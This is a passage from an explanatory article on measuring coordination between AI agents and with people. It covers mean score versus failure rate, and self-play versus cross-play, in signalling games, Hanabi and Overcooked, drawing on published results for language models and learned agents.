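A pair that has agreed what the light means earns 10 every time. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, and two strangers have no way to agree on one. If Bob follows the light, signalling averages 10q − 10(1 − q), where q is the probability that both players use the same convention. This average exceeds the guaranteed 5 only when q is above 0.75, and it is zero when the partner is equally likely to use either convention.

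In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that nothing favoured either convention, but turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2 reasoned that a lit bulb naturally means a dog and never considered bailing out. The pair lost 10 points.

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy made matters worse, reducing how often it removed the wall from about 75% of cases to about 5%. It acted as if a copy would share its idea of the natural convention, but the copies did not reliably agree.

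More capable models do not reliably do better. Qwen3-14B found the safe policy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 5's rate of removing the wall from 0% to 74%, but raised GPT-5.6 Sol's only from 6% to 11%.

### Eight every time, or ten most of the time

In Tiny Hanabi, each of two players receives card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C. The second player sees that choice and then makes their own. The reward depends on both cards and both choices.

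The original version has a single best policy, in which the first player plays A with card 2 and C with card 1. This scores 10 every time if the second player responds accordingly. Hayler and colleagues also made a symmetrical version, Tiny Hanabi Fixed, in which the reverse code works equally well, so strangers face the same problem as in Cat and Dog. In both versions, the players can avoid signalling by both choosing B, which always scores 8.

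The researchers observed risky pairs of policies that earned 10 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the other 20%. Their mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, the same as the safe policy earns. Under the measure used in the climbing game, which counts best outcomes, the risky pairs succeed in 80% of episodes and the safe pair in 0%. Counting zeros favours the safe pair, which never scores zero, while the risky pairs do so in 20% of episodes.

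Hayler and colleagues therefore report a coordination failure rate as well as the mean. This rate is the share of episodes in which the joint reward is at or below a threshold set for each game. In Tiny Hanabi the threshold is 0, so the failure rate is 0.20 for the risky pair and 0 for the safe pair.

### Nine games, with and without instructions

The researchers also tested a remedy they call a coordination-friendly definition, a short text that developers could agree to add to their agents' prompts. Under this definition, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and should check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use or whether the two players could swap roles.

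Besides the three games above, the tests included:

- **Ad-Hoc Conventions:** Cat and Dog over ten rounds, with coloured levers instead of animals. In a harder version, Alice presses buttons without knowing which signal each one sends.
- **Brittle Bridge:** two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long.
- **Narrow Tunnel:** two players must pass each other where only one fits.
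- **Matrix Game:** both players choose from 11 options at once. Certain combinations pay 1, a few near misses pay 0.02 and the rest pay 0.
- **Permuted Levers:** for ten rounds, two players earn a point whenever they pick the same one of five levers, but each sees the levers numbered differently.

The table gives the results for text agents, which are language models that read a description of the game and choose their moves one at a time. Separate instances of the same model played the two roles. Each figure comes from 100 episodes for the single-turn games (Cat and Dog, both versions of Tiny Hanabi, and Matrix Game) and 50 for the others. The ± values are standard errors.

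| Game (failure threshold) | Model | Score without instructions | Failure rate without | Score with instructions | Failure rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog (0) | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 ± 0.99 | 0.53 ± 0.05 | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 ± 0.49 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions (49.5) | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 ± 2.65 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 50.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
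| | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 ± 4.01 | 0.16 ± 0.05 | 50.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals (49.5) | Grok 4.1 Fast | 82.01 ± 3.30 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 49.64 ± 0.28 | 0.04 ± 0.03 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 76.95 ± 3.81 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 49.91 ± 0.09 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Tiny Hanabi (0) | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.38 ± 0.41 | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 8.22 ± 0.21 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 8.92 ± 0.30 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 7.64 ± 0.37 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
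| Tiny Hanabi Fixed (0) | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.80 ± 0.40 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 7.78 ± 0.14 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 7.88 ± 0.40 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 7.20 ± 0.29 | 0.13 ± 0.03 |
| Brittle Bridge (−20) | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 ± 48.5 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | −15.86 ± 0.49 | 0.30 ± 0.06 |
| | GPT-5.2 | −13.00 ± 0.48 | 0.10 ± 0.04 | −13.72 ± 0.50 | 0.10 ± 0.04 |
| Narrow Tunnel (−20) | Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.58 ± 0.17 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −5.94 ± 0.19 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
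| | GPT-5.2 | −8.92 ± 0.48 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | −8.38 ± 0.45 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Matrix Game (0) | Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.34 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.02 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 0.78 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |
| Permuted Levers (0) | Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.08 ± 0.36 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 6.28 ± 0.41 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 7.24 ± 0.38 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 6.88 ± 0.39 | 0.02 ± 0.02 |

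The instructions lowered the failure rate in 11 of the 18 rows, but the mean score rose in only five of those 11.

Mean reward and failure rate agree in Matrix Game. The game pays 1 or 0 in nearly every episode, so the mean is close to one minus the failure rate.

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, Grok's failure rate fell from 21% without the instructions to 3% with them, but its mean score hardly changed (7.80 and 7.78). Failed episodes score 0, so dividing the mean by the share of successes gives the average score of a successful episode, which was 9.9 without the instructions and 8.0 with them. Grok had switched from risky signalling to the safe choice, and the two policies happened to have almost the same mean. The standard errors (0.40 and 0.14 over 100 episodes) also suggest a switch, since they imply that individual rewards were about three times as spread out without the instructions.

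In the original Tiny Hanabi, where one signalling code is objectively best, the same instructions made GPT-5.2 worse on both measures.

### Brittle Bridge and its threshold

The bridge has five tiles, and the players choose simultaneously whether to step forward, step back or stay. The pair loses one point each turn until both are across. If both are on the bridge for two turns in a row, it collapses, the episode ends and they lose 1,000 points. A well-organised pair sends one player across first and finishes in about ten turns.

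With the instructions, Grok's mean score rose from −149.69 to −15.86, but its failure rate more than doubled, from 14% to 30%. One collapse in 50 episodes lowers the mean by 20 points. Without the instructions, seven episodes failed, and seven collapses would account for 140 of the 149.69 points lost. With the instructions, the mean is above −20, so no episode can have collapsed. The 15 failures must have been slow episodes, and the small standard error implies that they averaged no worse than about −21.

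Hayler and colleagues explain that the players became deadlocked, each waiting for the other to step onto the bridge. To cross efficiently, one player must lead and the other follow. The choice of leader is arbitrary, but the instructions discourage arbitrary roles.

A threshold of −20 counts a stalemate and a collapse as the same kind of failure. At a threshold of −500, Grok's failure rate would instead have fallen from 14% to zero. Both descriptions are accurate, and an evaluator has to decide whether wasting time is the same kind of failure as destroying the bridge.

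Without the instructions, GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 10%, close to Grok's 14%. But its mean could not be −13 if any of its five failures had been a collapse, so all five were delays. Here the mean reflects a difference in severity that the failure rate does not.

### What a zero failure rate can miss

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players have ten rounds with the same partner, and Bob learns the correct lever after each one, so they can build a convention as they go. Suppose Alice keeps the same code throughout, and Bob guesses in the first round and then adapts. They earn 100 if his first guess is right and 80 if it is wrong, because they lose 10 in the first round and earn 90 over the rest. Revealing the lever every round earns only 50.

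Grok averaged 95.80 without the instructions and 50.00 with them. Its failure rate still fell from 4% to zero, because the failure threshold of 49.5 is just below the safe total. A pair that always reveals the lever therefore never fails, however many points it misses. The 4% was two episodes out of 50, and since no episode can score more than 100, those two averaged no worse than −5. With the instructions, the agents gained an average of at most 55 points in each of those two episodes and gave up nearly 50 in each of the other 48.

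Under this threshold, even a small loss can also count as a failure. With permuted signals and the instructions, GPT-5.2 had one failure and a mean of 49.91. If the other 49 episodes earned exactly 50, the failed one earned 45.5, which is what a pair gets by revealing the lever nine times and having Bob bail out once after a signal.

Permuted Levers has the opposite problem, because its threshold of 0 counts a pair as failing only if it never matches in ten rounds. Two players who choose levers at random would average 2 points and fail in only 11% of episodes. The 2% failure rate that both models achieved is therefore much weaker evidence of coordination than the same rate would be in Cat and Dog.

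A mean score can hide breakdowns. Evaluators who use the failure rate instead can overlook opportunities that a cautious team never takes. The failure rate also depends on a number the evaluator picks, so comparing or averaging it across games is risky.

### When the steady 8 is worth preferring

An evaluator who cares only about expected reward has no reason to prefer either a certain reward of 8 or an 80% chance of 10. There are several good reasons other than expected reward to prefer the steady policy.

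The reward may understate the harm of a breakdown. If each zero also requires repairs that would subtract two points but are left out of the score, the risky pair is really worth 7.6. It is better to include such harm in the reward, but when nobody knows how large it is, a failure rate at least shows the evaluator how often breakdowns happen.

Large losses may also matter more than equally large gains. If the value of a reward grows with its square root, the certain 8 is worth 2.83 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53. The risky pair would then need to succeed in 89% of episodes to match the value of the certain 8.

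Uncertainty about partners is perhaps the strongest reason in these games. The 80% success rate applies only to a particular pair. If a new partner is equally likely to use either code, the success rate falls to 50% and the mean score to 5, while the safe choice still scores 8 as long as the partner responds sensibly. An evaluator who watches only a few episodes may also underestimate the danger, though confidence intervals for rare failures help. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023) note in *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* that people who learn from experience tend to underweight rare events.

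These reasons are weaker when a team will play many times and can recover from each failure. Over 100 independent episodes, the risky pair's total has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 40, so the variation largely averages out. If the risky pair succeeded 85% of the time, the steady policy would score half a point less per episode on average.

Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution better than relying on brittle conventions. Their view is persuasive in Cat and Dog, where strangers cannot do better than 5, and in Brittle Bridge, where failure can be ruinous. It is much harder to defend in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where partners have time to learn from one mistake.

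The researchers also had a language model write and revise the instructions. They selected versions by mean cross-play score, but told the model to avoid total failures before trying to raise scores. The resulting instructions are about a third as long as the original and direct agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible readings by a partner. They improved Grok's performance as a text agent more than the hand-written version did.

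### Agents that write their policy as code

Hayler and colleagues also tested code agents, for which a language model reads the rules once and writes a program for both roles. Self-play pairs the two halves of one program, which automatically share any arbitrary signalling code the model invents. Cross-play pairs halves of different programs.

The five models were Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each contributed one program to each of six separate grids, and every pairing within a grid played 100 episodes. The figures below are averages over the five models in runs without the extra instructions.

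| Game | Self-play score | Cross-play score, different models | Self-play failure rate | Cross-play failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 25.49 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 73.40 | 51.21 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 6.48 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
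| Brittle Bridge | −184.61 | −146.85 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 | −21.83 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Matrix Game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Permuted Levers | 4.58 | 5.49 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

In Cat and Dog, models looked perfect in self-play, with a score near 10 and a failure rate of zero, yet half of the episodes between different models failed. A failure rate measured with the wrong partners can miss breakdowns just as a mean score can.

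High scores in cross-play between programs from the same model can also mislead. Gemini's programs earned a perfect 10 with one another because they all adopted the same convention, but they averaged −1.63 with other models' programs. Opus 4.5's programs did not agree among themselves and averaged −7.50.

Many programs derived their convention from an ordering of the words. Some paired "cat" with "on" because each came first in its list. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok matched signals to levers in the order that the prompt listed them, while Gemini used alphabetical order, which gives the opposite code. Grok's program did not use the history of play, so it could repeat the same mistake in all ten rounds.

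Alphabetical order helped the models coordinate in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. They independently matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, and so scored 9.53 in a game that the researchers had designed to be hard for strangers. In the original game, the best code reverses this matching. Some programs used that code while others kept to alphabetical order, and cross-play failures reached 31%.

Cross-play beat self-play in two games. In Brittle Bridge, several programs by DeepSeek and Opus broke down even when their own two halves played together. In Permuted Levers, Opus scored 2.27 with itself, close to the 2 points expected from random choice, but its failure rate was 79%, compared with 11% for random choice. One of its programs shows how this can happen. Each player starts with the lever it sees as number 1 and copies its partner only if the partner's lever has a higher number than its own. If they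 start on different levers, each sees a higher number and copies, so they swap. Each then sees a lower number and stays put for the rest of the game. The pair therefore scores 10 in the 20% of episodes where their first levers match and 0 in the others.

The extra instructions helped code agents less than text agents. In Cat and Dog, they raised the cross-play score between models from −0.51 to 4.46 and almost eliminated failures. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, they lowered the score from 9.53 to 7.10 and raised the failure rate from 3% to 16%, because they discouraged the alphabetical convention that the models already shared.

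Reporting both measures also lets a reader catch errors. For pairs of Opus programs with the instructions, the paper lists a Cat and Dog score of exactly 5.00 and a failure rate of 83%. These cannot both be right, because if 83% of episodes scored zero or less, the mean could be at most 1.7. The scores are probably correct, since the failure rates in that column are nearly the same as those measured without the instructions.

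Hayler and colleagues found the same kind of misunderstanding between text agents in a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. Gemini hinted that two of GPT-5.2's cards were 1s, intending it to play the newer one. GPT-5.2 assumed a partner would never point to a useless card, and played the older one, which duplicated a card already on the table. The team lost its only life, and under the rules its score for the whole game became zero.

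## Hanabi scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

In the full game of Hanabi, a team with 24 points can lose them all by playing one wrong card. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for research on cooperation. Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack of each colour in order from 1 to 5, but players cannot see their own cards.

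On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all of one teammate's cards that match it. This uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team regains a token when it discards a card or completes a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit on any stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the team completes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when everyone has taken one last turn after the deck runs out. The team scores one point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores 0 if it loses all three lives.

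Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to fully identify the 25 cards it needs. Strong teams therefore rely on conventions that give a hint meaning beyond its literal content.

### Perfect games and lost games

The mean score does not measure how often a team reaches 25 or falls to 0. Suppose a careful team and a bold team each play 100 games. The careful team always scores 20 points. The bold team plays cards it is unsure of, and it has an average of 16 cards on the stacks when it loses its third life.

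| | Games with 25 points | Games with 20 points | Lost games | Mean if a lost game scores 0 | Mean if the team keeps its points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Bold team | 60 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 22.4 |

Under the standard rule the two teams tie, although the bold team plays perfectly in 60% of its games and the other never does. If teams keep the points they had when they lost, the bold team leads by 2.4 points. This change adds z·k to a team's mean score, where z is the share of games it loses and k is the average number of cards on the stacks when it loses.

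Real programs show a similar trade-off. Bard and colleagues compared two hand-written bots in three-player games. SmartBot had the higher mean score, 23.12 to FireFlower's 21.05, but FireFlower had perfect scores in 40.2% of its games and SmartBot in only 13.8%. FireFlower's creator designed it to win as often as possible rather than to raise its average. SmartBot can also be set to risk lives on uncertain cards. With more than two players, this produces more perfect games but a lower mean.

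These figures also limit how many games each bot can have lost. If q is the share of perfect games, the other games that the team survives score at most 24 each, so the mean M can be no larger than 25q + 24(1 − q − z). Rearranging gives

z ≤ (24 + q − M) / 24

SmartBot therefore lost at most 4.2% of its three-player games, and FireFlower at most 14.0%. FireFlower may have lost far fewer, since low scores in games it didn't lose would also lower its mean score. Bard and colleagues recommend publishing a histogram of scores along with the share of perfect games. A histogram would show how many games FireFlower lost.

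Papers score lost games differently. Bard and colleagues give them 0, as the published rules do, but note that much of the earlier research and a 2018 competition counted the cards played before the loss. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the Other-Play method, let losing teams keep their points in games with human players. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) does the same for language models and cites two earlier benchmarks, LLMArena and SPIN-Bench, as precedents. Hayler and colleagues used a 3×3 variant in which a lost game scores 0.

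Bard and colleagues expect the choice to matter little for agents that trained together, which seldom misread each other. Their experiments suggested it matters considerably for unfamiliar partners, who lose lives when they misunderstand each other.

### Training against a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Strangers who each pick one of the nine at random average 0.11 points. As in Cat and Dog, they do better with the safe choice, which here is the tenth lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

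Self-play training maximises the return J(π₁, π₂) of a pair of policies. Other-Play instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways of reordering the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own relabelling, so a pair cannot learn to give red and blue hints different meanings.

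The researchers trained agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method, with and without Other-Play, and with and without an auxiliary task in which agents predict whether a card is playable. For each of these four combinations, they trained 12 two-player models, using four network designs and three random seeds. They then played 10,000 games with every pairing of models from the same combination.

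| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four self-play scores are within 0.16 points of one another, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. In one case, a SAD agent used a hint of the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its SAD partner took it to mean "play your second card".

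The last column shows that a mean over pairings can also hide a breakdown. Each model appears in 22 of its grid's 132 cross-play cells. The two cross-play averages imply that the worst model trained with SAD and the auxiliary task averaged only about 0.5 points with its partners, while the other 11 models averaged 21.09 among themselves. With Other-Play added, the worst model still averaged about 20. Much of Other-Play's advantage over the auxiliary task alone therefore comes from avoiding one model that fails with every partner.

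Other-Play does not remove every private convention. One SAD agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that swapping the colours does not change.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. Teams with the Other-Play bot averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play bot averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. These averages include points from lost games. The Other-Play bot would still have been ahead if lost games had scored 0. Its average would have been at least 4.95, since a lost game holds at most 24 points, and the self-play bot's would have been at most 3.75, since its teams survived only three of 20 games.

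The self-play bot scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. This good cross-play score between seeds didn't guarantee that people could play with it.

### Closing the gap for learned agents

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to find. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided the need for this list by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play well with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried the same idea without success, but Cui and colleagues obtained competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

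*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method in which an agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy, different from its own, had chosen them. At the first level, the agent uses no conventions. In three-player games, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play (with agents from other training runs) and 12.18 in mixed teams with a bot that imitates human play. Agents trained by off-belief learning had much smaller gaps between self-play and cross-play scores, and scored higher with the imitation bot at every level.

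More recent work has used an ordinary learning algorithm to nearly close the gap. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used proximal policy optimisation, which normally includes a small bonus for keeping an agent's choices random. They made this entropy bonus several times larger during training, then had the finished agents always take their most probable action. A large bonus discourages agents from committing early to one of several equally good conventions. The researchers prove that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy.

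| Players | Small bonus: self-play | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: self-play | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, four-player teams scored close to the maximum of 25 with familiar partners and almost nothing with unfamiliar ones. Even an ideal team would average below 25 because some decks are unwinnable. Each setting had only four or five training runs, but the differences are far larger than the standard errors.

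The remedy does not work in Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, changed the input instead. Their agent, R3D2, receives the game as text, so two positions that differ only in colour give it almost the same input. Although R3D2 learns by self-play, agents from different training runs scored as well together as they did in self-play. R3D2 also cooperated better with agents trained by some other methods than those agents did with one another. Ramesh and colleagues put its self-play scores at 20 or more with two to four players and about 18 with five, well below those of specialised agents.

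Most of these cross-play scores come from one research group's code run with different seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether separate implementations of the same method would be less compatible. They trained Other-Play agents in Yokai with 22 variants of the code and kept the 11 variants that played well enough with themselves. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, which is not a meaningful gap. This is reassuring for developers who agree on a method, but the study covers only one game and does not test partners built with a different method.

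### Language models as partners

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 language models, filling every seat with a separate copy of the same model. Each model played ten games at each team size from two to five players. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people and more than 23 for the strongest specialised programs. The models kept their points when they lost all three lives, so their means would be lower under the standard rule if any games ended that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro played aggressively until it had lost two lives and sometimes lost the third before the deck ran out. Grok-3-mini consistently avoided losing lives, so the scoring rule would affect it less.

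The researchers also placed one Grok-3-mini agent in teams of o4-mini agents. The two models averaged 14.9 and 11.3 in single-model teams, and the mixed teams scored in between. Scores did not collapse as they did for Hu and colleagues, probably because these models had not trained together on Hanabi and so had not developed a private code that an unfamiliar partner wouldn't understand. The test covers only one pair of 2025 models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

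Results were less encouraging in another game, where *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether one language model could use a message to point another to a target word. Pairs of different models consistently did worse than pairs of copies of the same model. The same happened with the programs that Hayler and colleagues had models write.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) used more than 100,000 human games to build simulated human partners for Hanabi. Other researchers can test their agents with these partners online.

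### Teams that always stay together

Cross-play is arguably irrelevant to a team that will always be deployed together. Two robots that leave the factory as a pair can use any code, and a private code can be very efficient. The bot WTFWThat uses a mathematical scheme to pack information for all its teammates into a single hint. It averaged 24.89 in Bard and colleagues' five-player games and had a perfect score in 91.5% of them. A stranger would be unlikely to guess the scheme, but this does not make the bot a worse teammate for its own copies. Bard and colleagues accordingly treat self-play and play with strangers as separate challenges.

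The objection is sound as long as the team really never changes. Suppose that a share w of its games will be with unfamiliar partners. Its expected score is then

(1 − w) × self-play score + w × cross-play score

In Forkel and colleagues' two-player results, the agents trained with the large bonus have the higher expected score when w exceeds about 0.3%. With five players, where compatibility lowers self-play scores more, the threshold is about 3.5%. Retraining or replacing a single agent could raise a team's w above either threshold.

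To settle the dispute, the intended joint goal has to specify who the partners will be, how often they will change, and whether they can agree on conventions or watch one another play beforehand. Bard and colleagues' proposed test with strangers, for instance, lets an agent see ten of its new teammates' games before joining them for one. The goal also has to specify whether the team should aim for a high average score, as many perfect games as possible or as few losses as possible, because that choice would change how SmartBot and FireFlower rank even if each played only with familiar partners.

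## Cooking games in which one player can do the work

In Overcooked, one player can often leave the whole game to a teammate, which Hanabi prevents by making players take turns. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes Overcooked as one of the most popular benchmarks for agents that must coordinate with people or with unfamiliar agents. Carroll and colleagues based the benchmark on a video game of the same name. Two chefs move around a small grid and make onion soup. According to the instructions for human players in *CooT* (2025), the soup starts to cook once three onions are in the pot and is ready when a timer reaches 20. A player then brings a dish to the pot, fills it and delivers the soup.

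*MARS-RA* (2026) gives a common scoring rule, in which the team receives 20 points for each soup it delivers and evaluators report the total for the episode. A team can't raise this total merely by carrying onions, but the total doesn't show who made the soups.

Whether one player can make soup alone depends on the kitchen layout. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the players. One side has the onions and dishes, while the other has the pots and the serving station, so every onion and dish must cross the counter. In Counter Circuit, both players can walk to everything. They can pass onions across a central counter to save walking, but either can also make soup alone.

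*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses these two layouts to compare required and non-required cooperation. Cooperation is required when a team can complete the task only if every member takes part. In the open kitchen of Counter Circuit, a person may do all the cooking while an artificial partner keeps out of the way, like the robot that stood in a corner while its partner pushed the crate.

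### One onion, step by step

Biswas and colleagues count the occasions on which one player's action makes the other player's action possible. They first translate the game into STRIPS, a notation from research on automated planning. STRIPS describes a situation as a set of true facts, such as "the counter is empty". It describes an action a by three sets of facts:

- pre(a), the facts that must be true before the action
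- add(a), the facts that the action makes true
- del(a), the facts that the action makes false

Two actions by different players form an interdependence if the earlier one adds the facts that the later one needs. In the paper's notation, this is add(giver's action) ⊆ pre(receiver's action). Each interdependence involves an object, such as an onion. The table shows what happens to one onion in the open kitchen. The step numbers are invented.

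| Step | Action | Needed beforehand | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Player 1 puts the onion on the counter | Player 1 holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter | Player 1 holds the onion; the counter is empty |
| 14 | Player 2 picks it up | The onion is on the counter | Player 2 holds the onion | The onion is on the counter |
| 19 | Player 2 puts it in the pot | Player 2 holds the onion | The onion is in the soup | Player 2 holds the onion |

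The actions at steps 10 and 14 form an interdependence because the first adds a fact the second requires. The interdependence is constructive if it passes two further tests.

One test is whether the object ends up in the finished goal. The onion's last state is "in the soup", so it meets this test if the team serves that soup. It would fail if player 2 left the onion on another counter until time ran out. The other test rules out loops. The giver must not get the object back in the same state later, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. Two players who pass an onion back and forth earn no credit for it.

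The number of handovers depends on which facts the evaluator lists. For example, putting down an onion also leaves player 1 with empty hands. If the evaluator listed that as a fact, the action would add a fact that player 2 doesn't need, and the pair would no longer satisfy the definition as written. But once the facts are fixed, a program can count the handovers without anyone judging how cooperative the players looked.

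### Four kinds of partner

Biswas and colleagues tested agents trained with COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP. Each of these four methods uses self-play to produce a varied population of partners, then trains a new agent with partners from that population, mainly to maximise task reward. The aim is an agent that can work with unfamiliar partners.

The researchers paired these agents with a scripted partner, with copies of themselves, with learned models of human behaviour, and with people. They recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot study, leaving 31 in the final sample. The table gives average results for three of the four settings.

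| Partner | Agent | Open kitchen: reward | Constructive | Non-constructive | Forced kitchen: reward | Constructive | Non-constructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | COLE | 120 | 10.23 | 6.58 | 200 | 30.43 | 6.83 |
| | MEP | 100 | 1.05 | 10.19 | 140 | 29.5 | 7.53 |
| | HSP | 120 | 1.82 | 12.32 | 100 | 22.87 | 10.67 |
| | FCP | 60 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Human model | COLE | 100 | 7.52 | 10.98 | 200 | 35.00 | 3.32 |
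| | MEP | 140 | 1.05 | 12.21 | 180 | 29.5 | 9.53 |
| | HSP | 160 | 4.5 | 11.32 | 180 | 30.00 | 7.67 |
| | FCP | 100 | 6.02 | 15.02 | 120 | 24 | 4.0 |
| People | COLE | 76.21 | 1.89 | 6.29 | 56.87 | 11.37 | 2.87 |
| | MEP | 50 | 0.92 | 1.28 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 2.76 |
| | HSP | 41.11 | 1.38 | 2.13 | 60.55 | 12.05 | 3.08 |
| | FCP | 22.55 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 35.34 | 7.06 | 3.44 |

In self-play in the open kitchen, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points, but COLE's copies had 10.23 constructive interdependencies per episode and HSP's only 1.82. An evaluator who saw only the returns would miss this difference. With non-constructive interdependencies included, the totals were similar (16.81 for COLE and 14.14 for HSP), but most of HSP's were not constructive. FCP's copies earned 60 points with no interdependencies of either kind.

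In the teams with people, reward and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 in the forced kitchen and 0.19 in the open one. The two measures therefore shared about 66% of their variation (the squared correlation) in the forced kitchen and under 4% in the open one.

The scripted partner followed a fixed cooperative plan in the open kitchen to test whether agents would respond. It put onions on the counter for the other player to pick up, cook and serve. COLE averaged a reward of 36 and 0.60 constructive interdependencies, and ignored 89% of the handovers that its partner began. MEP earned a reward of 43.33 and ignored 76% of the handovers. HSP and FCP ignored every handover and delivered no soup.

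The agents responded similarly to people. In the open kitchen, COLE ignored 70% of the handovers that people started, HSP 81%, MEP 82% and FCP 98%. In the forced kitchen, each agent ignored between 37% and 41%.

Several of the paper's figures for MEP are inconsistent. With the scripted partner, MEP's constructive interdependencies average 0.83 in the table but 1.83 in the text. The table's averages are supposed to cover 50 runs, but an average of 50 whole numbers is always a multiple of 0.02, which neither figure is. Both would fit six runs, as would MEP's reward of 43.33 (13 soups over six runs). MEP also has the same pair of values, 1.05 and 29.5, in self-play and with the human model, although its rewards differ between the two, so one pair may be a copying error. The text also gives MEP's 140 as the highest open-kitchen reward with the human model, but HSP earned 160. These problems don't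 affect the contrast between COLE and HSP in self-play, but the MEP figures deserve little weight.

### Four handovers in every soup

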